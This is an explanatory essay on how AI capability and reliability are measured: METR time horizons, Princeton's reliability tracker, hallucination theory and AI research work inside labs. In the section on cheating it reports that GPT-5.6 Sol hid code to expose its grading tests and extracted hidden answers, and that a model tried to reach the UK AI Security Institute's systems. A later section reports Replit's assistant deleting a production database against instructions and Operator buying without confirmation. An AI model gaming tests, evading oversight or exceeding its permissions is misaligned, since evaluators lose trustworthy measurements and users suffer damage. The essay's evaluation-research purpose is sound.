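Claude had less expert help with an earlier result. In August Anthropic published a paper on the zeros of the zeta function that lists Claude as its author (Claude, 2026). It credits a person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, but attributes the argument and its verification to Claude. The result raised a lower bound in a question related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic says it did not expect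 the techniques behind the result to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

### Whether the models only recombine what they know

On 6 October OpenAI had also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that restricts where the zeros can lie without putting them all on one line. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that the proof mostly combined ideas "that people had toyed with" but had never put together. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the Riemann proof looked quite different at first glance. Judging whether he is right will require a readable account of the argument.

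Even if he is wrong and the whole proof only recombines known ideas, that would help the critics less than it seems to. In March Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that proving the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection is a recombination, and mathematicians have won their field's highest honours for finding one. The critics' claim was worrying for users of language models because it implied that the models could not get beyond what people had already worked out. Whatever we call the process, that implication is now false in mathematics.

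### From proofs to general ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI itself. Part of his case is that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI companies picked an easy target afterwards. The proof also came much earlier than forecasters expected. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035, and Tao had suggested in October that a proof might take until 2050.

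His argument depends on the word "tested". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving some theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). Lean will identify any correct proof with almost no human effort, but no program could sort 500 legal strategies like this. Together with the use of automatic checks in training, this is a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics than elsewhere.

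The Riemann project shows some of this difference. Claude cut the code by more than 99% within days, a task with a clear target because a program can count the lines and confirm that the proof still works. The explanation for human readers, which no program can grade, was still incomplete. But a few weeks is a short time to judge by, and people would also take a long time to explain such an argument.

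Writing raises the same difficulty. In late November thezvi quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who still finds it very hard to get models to write good prose, and Dan Hendrycks, who considers Google's Gemini 4 Neon great at writing. Writing has no equivalent of Lean to settle their disagreement. Language models also do worse on many tasks that need judgement, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that they could solve the toughest mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

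Success in mathematics therefore supports a fairly strong claim about tasks whose results can be checked, and a much weaker claim about other tasks. Critics can still argue that the models lack general ability, but the limit they point to is now a shortage of reliable checks. Some of the tasks that worry people, such as breaking into computers, do have reliable checks, because an attacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked.

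## How long a task a model can finish: METR's time horizon

Much software work also has reliable checks, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses them to measure how long a task a language model can finish. METR calls this the model's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

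Task length matters because several of the harms people fear would take long, connected work. Someone breaking into a company's network has to complete many steps and recover when one fails, and so would an AI system doing AI research by itself. If models could only finish short tasks, critics would have good reason to call these fears premature.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The reported time horizon of leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months. But models did much worse on tasks that require judgement, which the update also included.

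### How METR turns working times into a curve

METR first times human contractors, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and are asked to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For times of one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

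Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

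METR then runs an agent six times on each task, with a limit on time and tokens. Its staff look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced the method, human working time turned out to be a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

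p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h50 − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h50* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the part in brackets by the same amount as going from eight to sixteen. When *t* equals *h50*, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives *p* = 0.8.

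METR chose task length as its measure of difficulty because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never repair an error has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, so halving a small error rate doubles the length of task it can finish. Real agents repair some of their errors, so this only roughly explains why horizons can grow so fast.

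### What a 16-hour horizon means

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. We can calculate the whole curve from these two figures. Sixteen hours is 2.37 doublings longer than 3 hours and 6 minutes. The formula gives *p* = 0.8 when β × 2.37 equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so β is about 0.59. The model would then complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks.

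For a 99% success rate, β times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, which takes 7.8 doublings. A task that much shorter than 16 hours takes a person about four minutes. So a model that can finish a 16-hour task half the time might be dependable only on tasks of a few minutes.

The four-minute figure is only an illustration. The 16 hours is a lower bound, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them well. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent can't score above 99% if one task in a hundred is impossible. The figure also depends on the shape of the curve. If agents failed at a constant rate per step, as in the simplified calculation above, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

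The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which kind of task GPT-5 could do would have found it much more dependable than they would expect from the average.

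The time horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, not how long the agent spends working. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts.

### How fast horizons have grown

The figures in this table come from METR's current method. The interval shows how much an estimate might change with a different selection of tasks and runs.

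| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |

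METR published every row except the last in January 2026. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon 5.3 times as long. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 3.7 months. METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a line through all the leading models. In January it found a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, for the whole period since 2019. For models since 2023 it was 131 days, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days.

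Small differences in doubling time have large effects. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and with 89 days, about 17-fold. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November means tenfold growth in a year. That is slower than growth at the 89-day rate, but the newer estimate uses different tasks, so it doesn't show that progress has slowed.

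The choice of tasks can change the trend by itself. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, including a 55% increase for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

A new model can have a longer 50% horizon than earlier models without having a longer 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 80% horizon on the older tasks as 27 minutes, about the same as earlier models. It had become better at long tasks but no more dependable on short ones. Within about half a year, though, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly seven times as long. Over the longer run, METR finds very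 similar trends at 50% and 80%.

By early 2026 METR's test was running short of tasks hard enough for the leading models. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the point where it succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

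Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have been a statistical accident. This is a fair objection to inferring a sudden leap from one point on the chart, but it gives little support to the view that models can't do long tasks. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, is nearly three times the top of the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

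### How cheating changed one model's horizon

Cheating, like the shortage of long tasks, makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons from the same runs, depending on how it treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in a trial submission that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

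METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which puts Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted those runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. When METR left the cheating runs out, the estimate was 71 hours. The interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks.

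An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, succeeding without cheating in two, cheating in five and failing in three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester drops the cheating runs. With β at 0.6, the formula gives horizons of about 3, 43 and 10 hours, respectively. The long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, so a few disputed runs on them can change the horizon by a factor of ten or more.

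None of these rules gives the true figure. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, and counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it never did. METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before METR published it, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

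The UK's AI Security Institute has the same problem. In a July report quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, it said that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

Critics can reasonably treat this as evidence that test scores overstate what models can do. But it gives little reassurance about danger, because finding hidden files and getting around restrictions are useful skills for an attacker. METR agreed with the critics on one point, that limited ability was doing more than good behaviour to keep down the risk of catastrophic loss of control. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

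### Whether the human times are right

The horizon depends on the people METR timed as much as on the models. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

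These people are skilled but new to the project. An engineer who has maintained a program for years might fix in 20 minutes what takes a contractor four hours, because the contractor has to read the code first. METR accepts this and says that a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A company should therefore expect a model to be able to do less of its experienced staff's work than the horizon suggests.

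Other errors make the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, so people who worked on a task for a day and gave up don't count towards its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that used code written almost entirely by AI, found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Claude Opus 4.5 anything from about 2.3 to 12 hours.

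The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We should expect this if the error is similar for all tasks. If every human time is double what it should be, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the ratio between two models stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even an error of a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of progress.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it had, its times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional's, and its estimates of recent models' horizons would be too low. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's chart shows, which would weaken the critics' case.

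### Whether the trend extends beyond software

A bigger objection is that AI companies train their models on tasks much like METR's. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately focused training on these fields, where a program can check the answers. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gave models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A rising time horizon may therefore partly reflect how much companies have trained their models on checkable work.

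METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests models only through services that retain no data, which reduces the risk of contamination. These precautions can't remove the effect of training on similar tasks, but METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

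Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours in software, meaning it finishes tasks of that length half the time, but in another field its horizon is a hundred times shorter, or about ten minutes. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the second would reach 16 hours in about two years. A critic who looked only at the second field would be right about what the model can do there now but could be badly wrong about how long the weakness would last.

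Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists. For example, METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, and a mistake has serious consequences in only a few of them. METR concedes much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. It also rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could take over any job with an eight-hour day.

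On tasks of one broad kind, the time horizon of the leading models rose from a few minutes to many hours in three years, and that increase is real even if the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin goes too far when he finds it hard to say what of substance the chart measures, but he is right that it can't be used to estimate how many office workers a model could replace.

### The judgement tasks of November 2026

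In its November update, METR responded to the shortage of long tasks and the narrowness of the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The lengths of these long tasks are estimates, so the doubts about how long tasks take people apply to them too. The exponential growth continued on checkable tasks.

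Some of the new tasks tested whether models have the judgement that AI research requires. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. This task is close to METR's own daily work. It differs from most programming because running a test doesn't show whether it measures something worth knowing.

In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result is harder to interpret, since philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good, and any score depends on whose opinion is the standard. Still, we would expect this kind of weakness when training relies so much on automatic checks, which can't grade a philosophical argument or the choice of a research direction.

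Models have improved at designing tests, however. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". If no design was useful to METR's staff, the bar must be lower than what they would find useful. Two verbal grades a year apart show some progress, but we can't calculate a doubling time from them.

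Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who will soon join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. One reason is that people must score the work, which keeps the samples small. If researchers judged ten designs and rejected them all, the model's true rate of useful designs could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate it would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

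OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that the success of the company's agents in real research also varied greatly with the kind of work. Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do on the job. METR has begun to study real research directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

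Of METR's results, those on the judgement tasks support the critics most, but they are more relevant to some dangers than others. A system that ran AI research without people would have to decide which questions were worth asking, and in November 2026 models were still poor at a task of that kind. Someone who uses a model to search a program for security flaws has already chosen the question and can check the answers, so the model's weak judgement protects the program's users much less.

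## Whether agents succeed every time: a study of reliability

METR's 50% and 80% horizons describe average success over many tasks. A user can't infer from them whether an agent that booked the right flight on Monday would do so again on Tuesday. That depends on the agent's reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds over repeated runs and changed conditions. Critics who accept that language models have become very capable can still argue that the models are too erratic to achieve much, good or bad.

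Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents succeed every time in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They released a first version in February and later a final version that included newer models. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each run, and its runs are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.2^5), but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time (0.8^5). Researchers call these measures pass@5 and pass^5.

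Whether an agent needs to succeed every time or only once depends on whether someone can check its results before using them. An agent looking for a mathematical proof needs only one correct attempt, because Lean can be used to check each one. An airline's refund agent needs to succeed every time, because the money has been paid by the time anyone notices a mistake.

Now suppose another agent always completes 80 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 20. Its average is also 80%, and so are its pass@5 and pass^5. A company could learn which tasks to keep away from this agent, but it could never safely let the first agent work unsupervised. The company can't distinguish the two agents by running each task only once.

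### How the Princeton group measured reliability

The group took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

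The scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers the same 15 models.

| Dimension | What it asks | How the group measured it | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Five runs of each task | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults and changes in wording? | Tool failures at a rate of 20%, new data formats and five paraphrases of each instruction | 0.84 to 0.99 |
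| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent's own confidence rating after each task | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how severe is the harm? | A language model's review of the full record | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The consistency score for a task's result is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the group wanted to separate reliability from accuracy. The February version mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, which made the agents look less consistent than they were.

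Predictability consists of calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 70% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

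The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The group left safety out because a rare disaster would hardly affect an average.

### Whether reliability has stalled

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination improved little. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80%, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, which means it was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure 54% of the time, little better than chance.

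Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the group reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Every agent already scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. From the tracker's lowest-ranked agent to its highest, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The rise in reliability looks much smaller, but the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy. This compares different agents, not progress over time, so it doesn't refute the group's conclusion, but it makes the lag look less dramatic. The flat results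 on GAIA are better evidence for the group's view.

Those results may also depend on the harness, since the group used only one for each benchmark. On *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, the same team reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a different test with a newer harness, especially after staff corrected some grading errors. The group also found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that hosted copies, and it blocked access to both for the final version.

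The newest models on the tracker are well behind the leading models of December 2026. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives average results for some later models on 122 long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. These averages don't show how reliable the models are. Carbon's pass^5, the share of tasks it would pass five times in a row, could be anywhere from 2%, if it had the same chance on every task, to 45.9%, if it always passed the same tasks.

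### Why errors do not simply multiply

If an agent has a 99% chance of success at each step, the steps are independent, and it never corrects its mistakes, it would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Under these assumptions, agents won't complete long tasks reliably until models are almost perfect at each step.

But an agent that writes a faulty line of code may run a test, see it fail and fix the line. If it fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time.

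The steps aren't independent either, which can make matters worse. In 2023, the preview version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes kept repeating false claims after users had corrected them. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as a case where small faults grew over a long conversation, until Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Some errors also recur in every run. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a theory of one kind, in which the model must choose between two candidate answers and its training text favours the wrong one. Suppose a user supplies a document stating that a country's highest court sits in a small town. If the training text mentioned courts far more often with the capital, the model might still answer with the capital, and it would probably make the same mistake if asked again.

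The tracker's figures suggest that recurring failures are common, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks. One agent had an accuracy of 79% and scored 0.87 for consistency of results. If it had the same 79% chance on every task, it would succeed five times out of five on only 31% of them. But a task with mixed results scores at most 0.36, so to average 0.87 the agent must have got the same result all five times on at least about 80% of tasks. Given its accuracy, it must have succeeded every time on at least about 60% of tasks, with its failures concentrated on particular tasks.

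Repetition is therefore less useful than the arithmetic suggests, because running an agent again doesn't remove an error that it makes every time.

### Why models state falsehoods

The best-known errors of language models are hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

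Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns the base model. They show that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. A base model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody could work out a missing one from the others.

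We can estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear in it only once. If many birthdays appear exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all. The paper derives a lower limit on the error rate from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid the limit by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text, which is what the training rewards.

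The limit doesn't cover every kind of fact. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for base models to be wrong about arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly in their training data. Some errors also disappear as models improve. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one.

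The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model knows six answers out of ten and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 6 if it admits what it doesn't know and 7 on average if it guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined score answers this way, so developers who train for high scores also train models to guess.

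One proposal is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer should lose it 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should abstain. This would help, but it treats public tests as much of the problem, even though companies such as OpenAI choose what they reward in their own training.

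This theory supports the claim that no system can answer every question correctly, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. It doesn't prove that nobody can trust language models, as critics sometimes claim. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that false statements aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. However, a cautious model leaves more questions unanswered.

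Only measurements in real use can show whether a model makes false statements too often to be useful. A lower limit on the error rate for rare birthdays can't be used to estimate how often a model gets tax law wrong. One false sentence in a thousand may not matter in a list of party ideas, but it could kill someone in a list of drug doses. By May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) had described several effective remedies, such as letting models look things up, but the problem persisted even in leading models.

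The theory is also awkward for people who expect general AI to come from another kind of system. The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on the design of the network, so any system that learns facts by matching the statistics of a body of text would face the same difficulty.

### The same statistical task twenty times

False statements are only one kind of error, and a count of errors doesn't show how large they are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured the size of errors on a task from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Contestants had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The researchers, from New York University, gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2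 and had it write 20 separate programs.

Three of the programs failed to run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries, and none matched the best human entries. Five were very inaccurate, with typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations to be large. The researchers traced the extreme errors to subtle conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly.

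The error measure squares each error before averaging, so one absurd result could account for nearly all of the 219 billion. We can't tell from that figure how many of the 7,700 analyses were wrong. The program with a typical error of about 3, by contrast, had an average error of −2.8, so its estimates were far too low on most of the datasets.

One of the two worst programs produced 95% uncertainty intervals that contained the true effect about 95% of the time, as they should, but only because the intervals were on average 75 billion standard deviations wide.

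Anyone who glanced at an error of 219 billion would reject the result, and a simple automatic check could too. But the study shows that the same model, given the same instructions, can produce anything from competent work to nonsense. It also found that none of the 20 programs tried Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, a method that has consistently been among the best for this task, so a user who ran Codex 20 times and kept the best program would still have missed it.

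Perrett and colleagues go too far when they write that language models cannot reason. Their experiment didn't test that claim, and language models' results in mathematics make it very hard to believe. They also tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

### Reliability for a particular user

A model that is unreliable at statistics may be reliable at answering questions about train times. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, therefore argues that no single reliability figure can apply to all users. Zhao borrows from software engineering the operational profile, a list of the requests that a particular group of users makes, with the probability of each. The chance that the system fails on the next request is the sum, over all requests in the profile, of each request's probability times the system's probability of failing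 on it.

GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second would see about 87% success. A user with the reverse mix would see about 59%. Both could truthfully cite their experience with the same model in an argument about what language models can do.

Counting a system's faults can mislead for the same reason. In a study of IBM software, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

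Zhao wants developers to make testable claims. His example is a customer-service system that a company accepts only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a severe failure. If conversations were independent, 119 in a row without a severe failure would be enough (0.975^119 is just under 5%). To show a rate below 0.1%, the company would need almost 3,000. Conversations that share a customer or a faulty document aren't independent, so the company would need more conversations in practice. Zhao presents this as a research plan, and nobody has yet validated the whole method.

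### How unreliability bears on safety

Unreliability makes some dangerous uses of a model harder. An intruder who must stay unnoticed through a long series of steps may need every step to work, since one mistake could alert the defenders. Unreliability is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can try thousands of targets.

An agent's unreliability becomes dangerous in itself once a company gives the agent access to its systems. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Princeton University researchers warned, in a response to a request for information on agent security, that unreliable agents cause harms that vary widely in severity even when nobody is attacking them. Newer models broke far fewer rules in the group's τ-bench tests, where the most common violations were incorrect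 charges and refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that work with less supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable on its own. More reliable agents also require caution, because a trial can miss their rare failures. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a company that tests it on 200 tasks has an 82% chance of seeing no such mistake. If the company then gives the agent 10,000 tasks a month without review, it should expect about ten of these mistakes each month.

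## Research work inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

AI companies give their own agents long, messy jobs every day, usually with a researcher there to catch mistakes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released figures on this work since September 2026, and the figures seem to conflict. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from OpenAI's and Google's data that agents are reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

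Research at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produces better AI. If AI speeds up that research, a process called recursive self-improvement, the weaknesses critics find in today's models may not last long. But nearly all the data on whether this is happening comes from companies that sell the models, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### How OpenAI measured its own agents

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

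The tasks were ones that OpenAI's researchers had chosen to hand over during their work. OpenAI described its method in an earlier study, published in September. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method for November, so these details may not all apply to the newer figures.

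Leaving out unclear outcomes can change the result. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear. The success rate is 46% if we drop the unclear tasks, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%.

The choice of tasks matters more, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Some of the rates in this table come from OpenAI's introduction, and the others come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

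| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the average success rate would be 52%. If they learned to give agents three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the rate would rise to about 66% with no change in the model. OpenAI warned that this kind of shift in tasks may explain part of its gains, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The success rate could also understate the gains, since researchers who trust agents more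 may give them harder jobs.

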